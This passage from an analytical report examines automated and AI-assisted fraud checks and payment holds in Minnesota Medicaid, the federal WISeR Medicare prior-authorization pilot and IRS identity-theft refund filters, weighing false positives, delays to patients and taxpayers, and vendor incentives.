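New Mexico also imposed its freeze quickly, but clearing the providers took years. Medicaid's quarterly check doesn't prevent such delays, because law enforcement only has to confirm that the case is still under investigation. A slower investigation therefore leaves an innocent provider unpaid for longer. A better check would require investigators to show what they had found after a few weeks, and would release some or all of the money if the evidence had not grown stronger.

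New Mexico would have risked less by continuing to pay the organisations than Medicare would have by continuing to pay the catheter companies. The organisations had staff and patients and expected to keep billing Medicaid, so the state could have deducted any proven overpayment from later payments. They might have struggled to repay $36 million, but $1.16 million averages about $77,000 for each of the 15 organisations.

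People decided to suspend payments in both cases, so human approval alone did not protect the New Mexico providers. If software is to place holds by itself, it should target a new supplier's sudden spike in equipment claims rather than a working clinic's income. It could hold the supplier's payments for a few days while staff phone some of the patients. If the equipment has arrived, the supplier is paid a few days late.

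## AI review of Medicaid claims before payment in Minnesota

Since late 2025, Minnesota's Medicaid programme has used a similar system for 14 kinds of service. Software flags suspicious claims, and payment waits while state employees decide what to do. One important departure from the rule is that every claim for these services waits while the software runs, including those it never flags.

Governor Tim Walz announced the system on October 29, 2025, as concern grew about fraud in the state's social programmes. Two days earlier, the state had admitted to federal officials that its existing automatic checks and pay-and-chase approach were not enough, according to a letter quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *Minnesota Launches Pre-Payment Audit of High-Risk Medicaid Services*. The 14 services include autism therapy for children, personal care at home and rides to medical appointments. The state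 had already closed one of them, a housing programme, because of widespread fraud, but its providers have up to a year to bill for past work.

### From a flag to an investigation

Minnesota hired Optum, a division of the health care company UnitedHealth Group, to check the claims that the state pays directly. Claims that go through private health plans are exempt. *House Human Services Committee Hearing* (Connolly, 2026), a presentation by the state's Medicaid director, describes the steps. Optum takes about five days to analyse each two-week batch of claims and report the suspicious ones. State employees then spend about five days looking at each flagged claim. They can release it, ask the provider for case notes, or contact the patient to confirm that the service took place. If they suspect fraud, they can refer the case to the department's inspector general.

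The Minnesota Department of Human Services normally has 30 days to pay or refuse a clean claim and 90 days for a complex one, such as a claim with attachments. It told providers that some suspicious claims could take the full 90 days.

AI has a fairly narrow documented role in the system, which Optum's contract calls "AI-enabled". Optum's *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps turn the state's written policies into database queries, which analysts then check and revise. The queries search for problems such as more than 24 hours of timed services in one day or a missing authorization. They are more like Medicare's coding rules than its risk scores.

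Optum also recommends providers for the state to review and possibly suspend. By mid-January 2026 it had reported on 19 providers that had received $21.4 million for the claims in question, though it rated several of them a low priority. State employees make the final decision on these recommendations too.

### Few denials so far

In early 2026 the department and Optum were processing about 100,000 claims every two weeks. The first cycle produced just over 70 denials, or about 7 per 10,000 claims, and none were flagged for fraud, according to testimony reported by Minnesota Reformer (2026). Shireen Gandhi, then the department's temporary commissioner, expected to catch more fraud as the system matured.

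Finding no fraud in the first cycle is weak evidence that there was none. Investigators can rarely establish fraud in two weeks, and a query for impossible hours will miss a carefully prepared bill for a visit that never happened.

The software flagged far more than the state denied. On December 31, 2025, Optum reported 6,453 suspicious claim lines (items on a claim), worth $231,000. The state's ordinary system was already going to refuse a quarter of those lines. On January 15, 2026, Optum reported 12,281 lines worth $2.7 million, and more than four fifths of the money was for autism services. Optum had doubled its queries from 14 to 28, so the increase doesn't show that billing had become worse. The figures also don't give an exact false-positive rate, because a claim can contain several lines and some flagged claims may still have been awaiting a decision.

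More recent results are hard to find. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026), a page of updates and replies to critics, runs to November 2026. It gives figures for site visits, appeals and referrals to law enforcement, but not for claims refused in prepayment review or how long providers now wait. The department says that in 10 months it stopped payments to about 600 providers and referred them for criminal investigation, but it does not say how many of those cases began with Optum's software. A year after the announcement, the first cycle is still the best public evidence of what the review catches.

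### What a 90 percent flag rate means

Optum also ran its queries on $9.4 billion in claims that the state had paid over the previous 46 months. Optum's *Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) separates payments that broke a clearly stated rule from payments that the state might have stopped if its rules had been clearer.

| Service | Broke a clear rule | Clearer rules might have stopped it (original estimate) |
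|---|---|---|
| Autism therapy | $8.6 million | $1,051.8 million |
| Individualized home supports | $5.2 million | $429.6 million |
| Night supervision | $11.5 million | $196.2 million |
| Rides to medical appointments | $24.0 million | $17.4 million |
| Ten other services | $7.4 million | $54.0 million |
| All 14 services | $56.7 million | $1,749.0 million |

Optum reports a total of $52.3 million in clear violations, and the state and the press repeated that figure. It leaves out the first two services in Optum's list, housing and peer support for addiction, which add $4.3 million. With either total, clear violations account for about 0.6 percent of the money.

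An addendum later cut the larger estimate from $1.7 billion to just over $1 billion, according to a correction in FOX 9's *DHS Audit*. Optum's original figure for autism services was more than the state had spent on them in the period, which Alpha News reports was about $743 million. Optum had warned that its counts might include duplicates, and a claim that failed several tests may have been counted once for each test. The revised autism figure is $703 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Third-party' auditor investigating Minnesota fraud received millions in state Medicaid funds*.

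That is still about 95 percent of the spending. Optum flagged more than 90 percent of autism claims. This rate is weak evidence of fraud, though one legislator called it "a disgusting number". Suppose 10 percent of claims were fraudulent and the software flagged every one. If it flagged 90 percent of all claims, only 11 percent of the flagged claims would be fraudulent, barely more than in a random sample. In the earlier invented example, a flagged claim was about fifteen times as likely to be bad as a random one.

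A flag rate this high mostly shows that the software's criteria for a proper claim differed from what the state had been accepting. Optum applied some of its tests where policies lacked defined billing codes or did not specify when billing was appropriate. Connolly said that the software might be flagging claims that should be paid, or that providers might not have learned to file correctly. Claims that clearly broke a published rule accounted for only about 1 percent of the autism money.

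Fraud in autism services is nevertheless real. According to the Star Tribune's *Report reveals widespread billing issues in Minnesota autism program* (2026), prosecutors have charged several people, and the number of providers grew from 41 in 2018 to 328 in 2023. Vague rules also help dishonest providers, who can bill for excessive services and blame the wording. The state therefore needs to clarify its rules before reviewers can learn much from a flag. Until then, holding every flagged autism claim would mean holding nearly all of the programme's money.

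### The December delay

In late December 2025, a few days before payday, providers learned that the state had delayed all payments for the 14 services. According to KVRR's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services*, the delay covered both legitimate and suspicious claims. Providers said it disrupted payrolls and left patients without care, and some said payment delays had forced organisations to close. No published count shows how many workers or patients it affected.

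The department had warned in October that the new process might cause delays, but also said it was not holding all claims for 90 days. A provider could reasonably have expected the state to hold only suspicious claims. Josh Berg, a service director at the disability organisation Accessible Space, supported checking claims before payment but criticised the department for "not thinking through the consequences".

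Providers are now permanently paid two weeks later than before, though the department describes the delay as a one-time step to make room for the reviews. A provider that spends $50,000 on wages every two weeks needs an extra $50,000 in the bank for as long as it operates. In Optum's historical data, the combined bill for the 14 services averaged about $94 million every two weeks.

By comparison, the first batch of flagged claims was worth $231,000. The state could have paid everyone on time in December while it tested the software, then held only flagged claims. At worst, it would have paid a small amount for bad claims, which it could still try to recover. One obstacle may have been the state's claims system, which Optum found had no status for claims under investigation before payment. Optum said that adding one could take months, and recommended an automated way to hold and release selected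 claims quickly. A state that wants to place narrow holds needs a way to do this before it buys a better fraud detector.

### Did the review reduce fraudulent billing?

Optum reports that the state paid $165 million less for these services in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. It calls this "cost avoidance" and attributes it to a decline in inappropriate billing. FOX 9's description of the money as denied claims can't be right, because Optum delivered its first findings on unpaid claims on the last day of the quarter.

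The December delay may explain much of the decline. If Optum counted payments by the date the state made them, moving one payment cycle into January would have cut the quarter's total by about $94 million, more than half of the decline. If it counted them by the date of the service, many claims would have been missing from the total because providers have a year to file. The state had also closed the housing programme and stopped paying many suspected providers, which could also have lowered payments without the new software.

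Some fraudsters probably stopped billing because they knew the state was watching. Honest providers may also have closed or served fewer people, and Optum's figures can't separate these effects. The review covers only claims that the state pays directly, so a better test would compare those claims with claims for the same services under private health plans. It would also follow patients, as Eliason and colleagues did for dialysis rides, to see whether they lost care they needed.

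Another policy will complicate any such study. In the first half of 2026 the state made about 5,600 high-risk providers prove again that they qualified for Medicaid, and visited them unannounced. It sent removal notices to 3,411 of them, mostly over paperwork or failed site visits, and referred 59 to its inspector general. By October more than half of those that received notices had met the requirements and been reinstated. A drop in billing during 2026 could therefore reflect paperwork problems unrelated to prepayment review.

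### What Optum gains from large savings figures

The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *MNSITE Work Order Contract* (2025) pays Optum $177 an hour, up to about $2.3 million, instead of a share of the savings. Optum therefore earns nothing extra when a claim is denied, unlike Medicare's recovery auditors. But the contract describes the year's work as a foundation for installing two Optum products, and large estimates of possible savings help Optum sell those products.

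A separate report, Optum's *Claims Editing System Assessment* (2026), tested one of those products on the state's past claims and presented the results as a "value story" about extra savings. The test may be accurate, but the state should have someone other than the seller check the estimated savings. An independent reviewer could examine a random sample of flagged claims and report how many were flagged in error. The state could then judge the software by its accuracy instead of by the value of the claims it flags.

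The state also keeps secret the details of the weaknesses Optum found, so that fraudsters can't exploit them. Secrecy is sensible for some tests, but honest providers can't correct a billing habit if they don't know it triggers a flag. They may respond by documenting far more than a reviewer needs, which takes time away from patients. Optum's reports don't measure this effect. Optum recommends publishing clear policies so that providers can tell how the state will judge their claims.

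### Federal holds on Minnesota's money

While Minnesota was holding payments to providers, the federal government was deferring Medicaid payments to the state. In a deferral, CMS withholds the federal share of Medicaid spending that a state has already made, and the state must show that the spending was allowable. If CMS then refuses to pay, the decision is called a disallowance. KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026) puts the total deferred between February and July 2026 at $549.7 million, of which the state contests $519.2 million.

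| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Deferral for July to September 2025 | $259.5 million |
| April 29 | Deferral for October to December 2025 | $91.2 million |
| July 21 | Deferral for January to March 2026 | $199.0 million |
| November 6 | Disallowance of part of the February deferral | Over $112 million |

CMS also threatened to withhold about $515 million a quarter from future funding, a separate action that the state appealed.

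Federal officials say they are protecting taxpayers from fraud that Minnesota failed to control. They cite suspicious billing by high-risk providers and, in their letters, also question spending on people without a qualifying immigration status. In July, CMS administrator Mehmet Oz said most of the latest deferral was for bills from providers Minnesota itself had removed, according to Disability Scoop's *Medicaid Withholds Over $1 Billion In Funds To States* (2026). Oz also said CMS would return the money if the state could show it was well spent. In its July letter, CMS (2026) called the deferral "standard business practice" for unresolved issues. A federal court declined to block the February deferral, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Weaponizes Fraud Against Medicaid in Minnesota* (2026).

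CMS says its analysis, which uses machine learning, identified 870 providers with a high risk of fraud or abnormal billing. Minnesota replies that CMS has not shared the evidence, and that the state can't investigate these providers or stop their payments without knowing why CMS flagged them. It also argues that removing a provider over paperwork does not establish fraud, and that it made those removals under a plan CMS had demanded. CMS approved the plan in March and acknowledged in October that the state had met every milestone so far.

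Perhaps Medicaid shouldn't pay a provider that can't prove its staff passed background checks, even if the provider never lied. But most of the providers that received removal notices later qualified, so the notices are poor evidence that their earlier bills were wrong. CMS may want to keep its fraud tests secret for the same reason Minnesota does, but it could share them confidentially with the agency that has to act on them.

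The first deferral lasted more than eight months before CMS disallowed part of it. CMS could reverse the deferral, but Minnesota had already paid the providers and says it can't legally use its budget reserve to replace the money. The state's early review found that CMS had rejected claims over missing signatures, dates and addresses, according to MPR News' *Trump administration denies Minnesota more than $112M in Medicaid reimbursements* (2026). CMS had examined 330 of more than 6 million claims, and the state says the amount refused was roughly 1,000 times the value of the claims first identified.

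A sample of 330 claims may be large enough. If CMS chose the claims at random, it can estimate the share with errors to within about 5 percentage points, though its estimate in dollars could be less precise. The state's questions about how CMS chose the claims and calculated the total are more important than the sample's size. If the disallowance stands, Minnesota will have a strong reason to demand perfect paperwork from every provider.

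## AI and advance approval in Medicare: the WISeR pilot

Minnesota's reviewers check claims after patients have received care. In a federal pilot that began on January 1, 2026, private companies using AI help decide before a patient has a treatment whether Medicare will pay for it. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Each state has one company that reviews the requests.

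The pilot covers 13 kinds of service. The most common is the epidural steroid injection, a treatment for back pain. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists skin substitutes (products for covering wounds that won't heal), deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval before. In 2023 it did so for less than 1 percent of its spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

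CMS chose these services because it considers them prone to fraud or of little value to patients. When it invited companies to apply, CMS cited an estimate that waste makes up 25 percent of US health spending. Skin substitutes are the clearest target, since they accounted for more than four fifths of Medicare's spending on these services in 2024 and had already attracted fraud. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that advance approval could also steer patients away from treatments they don't need, and an unnecessary operation carries risks. The pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, and providers with an approval know before treating a patient that Medicare will generally pay.

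### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the steps. The provider sends the patient's records to the company, directly or through Medicare's regional payment contractor. The company can dismiss the request if basic details, such as the patient's Medicare number, are missing or invalid. Otherwise it uses software and clinical staff to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days.

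If the company refuses a request, it must explain why. The provider can resubmit the request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. But the provider can formally appeal only a denied claim, so it must first treat the patient without approval and submit a claim that Medicare is certain to deny. A clinic that can't afford to do the work unpaid therefore can't appeal, even if it has a good case.

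Providers may also skip the request, treat the patient and bill afterwards. Medicare then holds the claim while the company asks for the records. The provider has 45 days to send them, the company has three more days to decide, and Medicare denies the claim if no records arrive. For the patient, this route comes much closer to a reversible check, because the treatment goes ahead and only the payment is delayed. The provider takes the financial risk, which may be tolerable for an injection but not for an expensive implant.

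CMS also told the companies to start exempting reliable providers in July 2026. A provider qualifies by making at least 10 requests and having at least 90 percent of them approved. The exemption lasts a year or more, during which the company may ask for records on up to 10 claims a year.

### Software can approve but not refuse

CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal but does not require this for approvals, so software may speed up an approval but may not refuse a treatment on its own. This comes close to the rule of letting AI act alone only where people can undo its mistakes. A patient may miss a treatment because of a wrong refusal, but a wrong approval leaves the doctor and patient where they would have been without the pilot. An approval can still contribute to something irreversible, such as needless back surgery, but only if a doctor recommends the surgery and the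 patient agrees.

The guide doesn't require a clinician to review a dismissal over a missing detail, because such a dismissal involves no judgment of whether the patient needs the treatment. This leaves a gap in the protection, since the provider has to submit a new request and the patient waits just as long as after a refusal.

Some states have a similar rule for insurers. The Artificer Health blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington, Texas and Arizona, all in the pilot, as states that bar denials made by AI alone. As written, WISeR's rule is at least as strict, since it requires a clinician to review each refusal. But a company can satisfy either rule by having a clinician click "agree" on whatever the software recommends.

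Whether the review is a real check depends on how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. No public figures exist for either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who make the final decision. AJMC reports that the American Medical Association has accused private insurers of "systematic batch denials with little or no human review". That accusation comes from a doctors' lobby and isn't about WISeR, but it shows how human review could fail.

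According to records EFF obtained, two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, or about 330 every working day. If a clinician spent 15 minutes on each refusal, the two companies would need about ten clinicians working on refusals full-time. At two minutes each, they would need fewer than two. CMS could get some idea of how long clinicians spend on each refusal by asking how many clinicians each company employs.

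Only Texas has figures that suggest how often clinicians disagree with the first decision. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 percent of requests there are approved on first submission, rising to 84 percent after physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health, review them. If the 62 percent reflects the software's decisions alone, the physicians approved more than half of the requests that the software did not, which would make them a substantial check. But part of the increase may come from providers sending records they had left out, and the figures don't show whether the physicians were right about the remaining 16 percent.

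CMS could test the companies' clinician review directly, and at little cost, by sending a sample of requests to a second group of clinicians who can't see the software's recommendation or the company's decision. If the company's clinicians agree with the software much more often than the second group does, their review is largely a formality. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions, but by June 2026 it had not released comprehensive data on the pilot, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

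### What a refusal is worth to the company

The companies earn nothing from an approval. They earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not end in a paid claim, and the guide gives the formula:

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average spending per visit for the service in that region, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those denials. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company with a good score, 95 percent for a middling score and 90 percent for the worst.

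A company gets no fee if it later approves the same request on resubmission or if the claim succeeds on appeal, and it must return any fee already paid. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this design discourages wrong refusals. The company can earn only one fee per patient for a given service and pays for every review itself, so each resubmission costs it money.

A hypothetical example shows when these safeguards work. A service has a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 4 percent, which makes the fee $240. A company refuses 1,000 requests, 700 of them correctly and 300 wrongly. Half of the 300 wrongly refused patients get approval on resubmission. Of the other 150, 15 have the treatment anyway and win on appeal, and 135 give up or pay for it themselves. The company collects $168,000 for its correct refusals and $32,400 for the 135 wrong refusals that were never reversed.

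Suppose the mistakes also push the company into the lowest quality band. Its fees would fall by 10 percent, from $200,400 to $180,360, which is still about $12,000 more than it would have earned with no mistakes and a perfect score. Reviewing the 150 successful resubmissions at $30 each would cost $4,500, reducing that gain to about $7,500.

The penalty can deter some mistakes because it applies to all of a company's fees. If 5 percent of the refusals that earned a fee were wrong, a company in the lowest band would lose more from the penalty than it earned from those mistakes. Above 10 percent, the company would profit from its mistakes even at the lowest score, ignoring the cost of reviews. The formula therefore discourages occasional errors better than frequent ones, when it should do the opposite. The score also depends on timeliness and other measures, so a fast but careless company might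 not fall into the lowest band. CMS can also impose stronger sanctions, including withholding payment and removing a company from the pilot.

The company loses its fee if a refusal is overturned on appeal, but that protects few people if few appeal. When a patient gives up after a wrong refusal, the company earns the same fee as when it refuses treatment the patient didn't need. The same letter from Congress cites an inspector general's finding that 75 percent of refused requests in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover some patients, were overturned on appeal. That figure presumably covers only appealed refusals, but it suggests that many patients who don't appeal would have won.

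Medicare's recovery auditors also earned a share of what they found, but the hospital patients in those cases had already had their treatment. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a legal decision requested by four senators, GAO found that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from the regular contractors to the companies. Medicare pays those contractors for the cost of their reviews, and they still issue the denials but must follow the companies' decisions. GAO concluded that the new technology and the way the companies earn money could affect which claims Medicare pays, so CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress first. The legal question was about possible effects, and GAO said the actual effect on decisions was unclear.

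In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A temporary spending law that expires on December 11 has kept the pilot running.

### Late letters and missing portals

CMS found problems within weeks. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* quotes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. EFF's lawsuit later made the letters public.

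| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after CMS extended the deadline by a month | None in the released records |
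| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

These are mostly administrative failures. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the three-day limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that this finding concerned the company's speed, not the accuracy of its AI.

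EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, whereas Cohere eventually approved 84 percent in Texas. Both work under the same pay formula, so the formula can't by itself explain the gap. Providers in the two states may have submitted different kinds of requests, or one company may have read Medicare's rules more strictly. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 92 percent of requests at least in part, but they review many kinds of care. CMS picked the pilot's services because it suspected waste, so even perfect reviewers would probably approve a smaller share of requests.

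Ohio's experience shows that allowing a company to approve requests automatically isn't enough to prevent delays. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the system was ready. Approving everything is the safer choice for patients when a check isn't working. Yet in March, Ohio providers complained of waiting weeks for an answer, and one reported cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. The regular contractor's computer system has to create this number, which providers put on the claim to show that a decision exists. Lawmakers quoted by Healthcare Dive say the official turnaround time of one to three days appears to leave out this step.

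The longest documented waits are in Washington. At the University of Washington's medical system, approval times rose to between 15 and 20 days, from one day for urgent requests and three days for standard ones, according to a report by the Office of Sen. Cantwell. Hospitals in the state said that approval times for some procedures rose from about two weeks to between four and eight weeks. The senator opposes the pilot and the hospitals lose money on delayed procedures, but CMS's own records support their general account and include one request that went unanswered for 83 days.

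### Fewer injections

The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a study that compared electronic health records in the six states with those in the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer epidural steroid injections, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other covered services, than expected from the trend elsewhere. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes behind those estimates.

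| Service | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other covered services | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

If doctors in the six states had been cutting back on this kind of care for some other reason, services that CMS almost included should have fallen too, but the difference for those services (last row) was not statistically significant. The effect on the patients under review may be larger than 15 or 20 percent, because the records include people with other insurance, who didn't need Medicare's approval.

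Delay alone could explain some of the fall. If every procedure took place four weeks late but every patient was still treated, the number of procedures in the first 26 weeks would be about 15 percent lower, because those due in the last four weeks would not have happened yet. But the whole shortfall would come in the first quarter, when almost nobody would be treated for four weeks, and the number in the second quarter would be normal. The study found that the shortfall shrank in the second quarter but did not disappear. Some patients therefore probably went without the procedure altogether, unless the waits kept getting longer.

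Hannah Neprash, the lead author, said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary." Eliason and colleagues could answer that question for dialysis ambulance rides because they followed the patients' health for a year and the missing service was transport rather than treatment. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of WISeR patients. It would need to measure pain and mobility as well as hospital visits and deaths, because going without a back injection is rarely fatal.

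### Whether a delay can be undone

Most of the covered services can wait a few days without much harm, and the pilot exempts emergency care. If every company had met the three-day limit, the delay would have been close to reversible for most patients. But when someone in pain waits several weeks for an injection, Medicare can't undo those weeks of pain by later approving the injection and paying for it in full.

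Ohio providers told CMS that patients were calling in tears, and one described three who cried at the bedside while waiting for approval of a procedure to repair fractured bones in the spine. These complaints illustrate the harm, but they came from people who chose to fill in a feedback form, so they can't show how common such cases are. A patient's condition can also worsen before treatment begins, and Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026), in a paper for a medical informatics association, say this can raise the total cost of care. In that case the delay also costs Medicare money.

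Some patients stop trying to get approval. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. On one of these trips, in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He returned for the injection about a month later, having driven ten hours in total. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, he didn't go. Patients like Curry may drop out without being refused, so they would not appear in the denial or appeal figures. The study of health records also can't distinguish patients who gave up from those who never needed the treatment.

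CMS could limit this harm by treating a request as approved if the company misses its deadline. The guide sets a deadline but gives the patient no remedy when the company misses it. If Texas is typical, about five in six of the late requests would have been approved anyway. CMS would need to exclude surgery and implants, where a wrong approval may do lasting damage, and skin substitutes, where fraud is the main worry. Repeat injections for patients whose earlier ones helped would be a good place to start.

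CMS might also add services to the pilot in later years, including air ambulances, MRI scans and cancer treatment, according to a June 2025 planning document among the records EFF obtained. In it, the agency acknowledges that some of these services would need approval on an urgent or emergency basis. Even a three-day wait could permanently harm patients who need such approvals, and several of the companies could not reliably meet the three-day limit for back injections in their first months.

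## Held tax refunds and automated fraud debts: the IRS and Michigan

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, holds millions of taxpayers' refunds each year because its software has flagged their returns as possible identity theft. About half of those returns turn out to be legitimate. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency also relied on software that was often wrong, but there a flag could become a formal finding of fraud overnight, followed by heavy penalties and seized wages.

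### How the IRS holds a refund

A thief with someone's Social Security number can file a tax return in that person's name and claim a refund. Once the IRS has paid, it may not know who received the money, so it looks for identity theft before paying. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the screening steps.

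In the 2025 filing season the IRS had 76 identity-theft filters, which select returns with features of known and suspected thefts. The IRS stops processing a selected return, which also stops the refund, and compares the return with other data. If the data confirm who filed it, the IRS releases the return without contacting the taxpayer. Otherwise it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove their identity and confirm the figures on the return. They can do this online, by phone, by post or at a local office. The IRS then sends the refund unless another check stops it.

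| | 2024 | 2025, to late November | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns selected | 4.4 million | 3.0 million | 7.5 million |
| Refunds claimed on them | $42.5 billion | $39.6 billion | $82.1 billion |
| Confirmed identity thefts | 185,000 | 144,000 | 329,000 |
| Revenue protected | $4.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion |

### How often the filters are wrong

Only about 4 percent of the selected returns are confirmed thefts, but the other 96 percent aren't necessarily legitimate. According to TIGTA, 55 percent of the returns selected in 2023 and 52 percent of those selected in 2024 were legitimate, compared with an average of 59 percent from 2018 to 2022. Many of the remaining returns were never verified. Some of them presumably belong to honest people who never answered the letter, so the true share of legitimate returns is probably higher.

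Even so, these flags are right far more often than the 15 percent in the earlier invented example. The filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns in 2024, about 1.4 percent of all returns filed that year.

Widening fraud filters to catch more thieves can also flag many more legitimate returns. In 2024 the IRS widened some filters to cover a group of returns that they had previously skipped. (The public version of the audit blacks out which group.) Selections from the group rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22 to 50 percent. Among the 185,000 additional returns, the legitimate share was higher, at about 62 percent (114,000 returns). The change may still have been worthwhile, since the other 71,000 could have included many thefts.

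Other IRS filters have done worse. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers, reported a false-positive rate of 81 percent for one set in 2018. According to its *Fraud Detection Filters*, this set looked for false claims about income and tax withheld, not for stolen identities. The identity-theft filters had a false-positive rate of 63 percent that year.

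Part of the 2018 problem was that wage forms arrived late. The IRS checked returns against the forms that employers send in, but by early February it had received only 42 percent of those it expected. It held legitimate refunds for about 40 days, in some cases waiting for a form that was already on its way. By the same point in 2019, the IRS had more than twice as many wage forms. It also began checking for new ones daily instead of weekly, and released a refund at once if the mismatch would not change the amount. By late February, it had identified for release more than half of the returns that one of its busiest filters had selected.

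Getting information sooner would still help the IRS catch more fraud without making honest taxpayers wait longer. Companies that pay pensions have until March 31 to report them. In the 2024 season the IRS didn't yet have those reports for 15 million of the 20 million returns that listed such income, and these returns claimed more than $46 billion in refunds. TIGTA recommended asking Congress for an earlier deadline. This would burden the companies, but the IRS estimates it could protect another $944 million over ten years.

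### How long people wait

In 2023 and 2024, the IRS took an average of 13 days to post returns after taxpayers proved their identity. TIGTA did not examine how long it took taxpayers to do this, which can be the hardest part.

The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the IRS selected about 2.6 million returns for identity checks between January 1 and April 18, 2026. By April 18, 887,000 taxpayers had proved who they were, and the IRS had released another 269,000 returns using its own records, up from 24,000 a year earlier. It had also confirmed 59,000 identity thefts. About 1.4 million returns were still unresolved.

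The phone line for these taxpayers received 2.4 million calls during the season, and only 19 percent reached an employee. The IRS had lost more than a quarter of its workforce in a year and had moved staff from the phones to written cases. The number of fully staffed local offices fell from 102 to 42. IRS managers say most people verify online, so these shortages matter most to those who can't.

The National Taxpayer Advocate counted 1.1 million taxpayers whose refunds arrived later than the IRS's normal processing time. They waited about five and a half weeks on average. The count includes delays from errors and other checks as well as identity holds. Some of them needed the refund for rent, food or medical bills.

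In 2012 the National Taxpayer Advocate examined a sample of cases in which people had asked the office for help with held refunds. Just over half had claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, and they waited more than three months for a median refund of $5,175. Their refunds made up 38 percent of their income. People who ask for help are probably in more trouble than most, but for them the delay was more than a minor inconvenience.

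Victims of identity theft wait much longer. If a thief's return gets past the filters and posts to the real taxpayer's account, the case goes to a separate programme, where the average case took 600 days in fiscal 2026 and more than 500,000 people were waiting. The IRS fairly cites these delays in defence of its filters, since they come from missed thefts rather than wrong holds. A missed theft costs the government a refund and also leaves an honest taxpayer with a long wait. The earlier formula included only the payer's loss, so it understates the case for holding a refund here.

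### When nobody answers the letter

Many held refunds never reach verification. About half of the letters the IRS sent in 2022 got no response, according to *Lengthy Issue Resolution Delays and Inadequate Notices Burden Taxpayers*. Bloomberg Law's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* (2025) reported that about 1.5 million requests were unanswered at the close of the 2025 filing season.

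In most cases the IRS sends only one letter asking the taxpayer to verify their identity. If it hears nothing, it presumes that the return came from a thief, keeps the refund and eventually archives the return. Thieves have good reason not to answer, because they will struggle to pass an identity check, but an honest taxpayer may have moved, misunderstood the letter or never received it. The IRS also destroys letters that the post office returns as undeliverable, although they are good evidence that the taxpayer didn't know about the request.

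The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024) shows that a taxpayer's failure to respond to the IRS does not prove identity theft. The IRS had archived 1.6 million returns for 2020, with $4.8 billion in frozen refunds. It had archived another 49,510 that turned out to be legitimate, and those taxpayers took an average of 18 months to prove their identity.

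The office then identified about 88,000 people whose frozen 2020 returns looked legitimate. For example, they had claimed a refund the following year without triggering the filters, and the withholding they reported roughly matched their employers' forms. In December 2023, as an experiment, the office wrote to a random sample of nearly 4,000 of them, offering help with the identity check, and sent a second letter about a month later.

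| Result after the letters went out | Sent letters | Not sent letters |
|---|---|---|
| Proved their identity | 7.2% | 3.1% |
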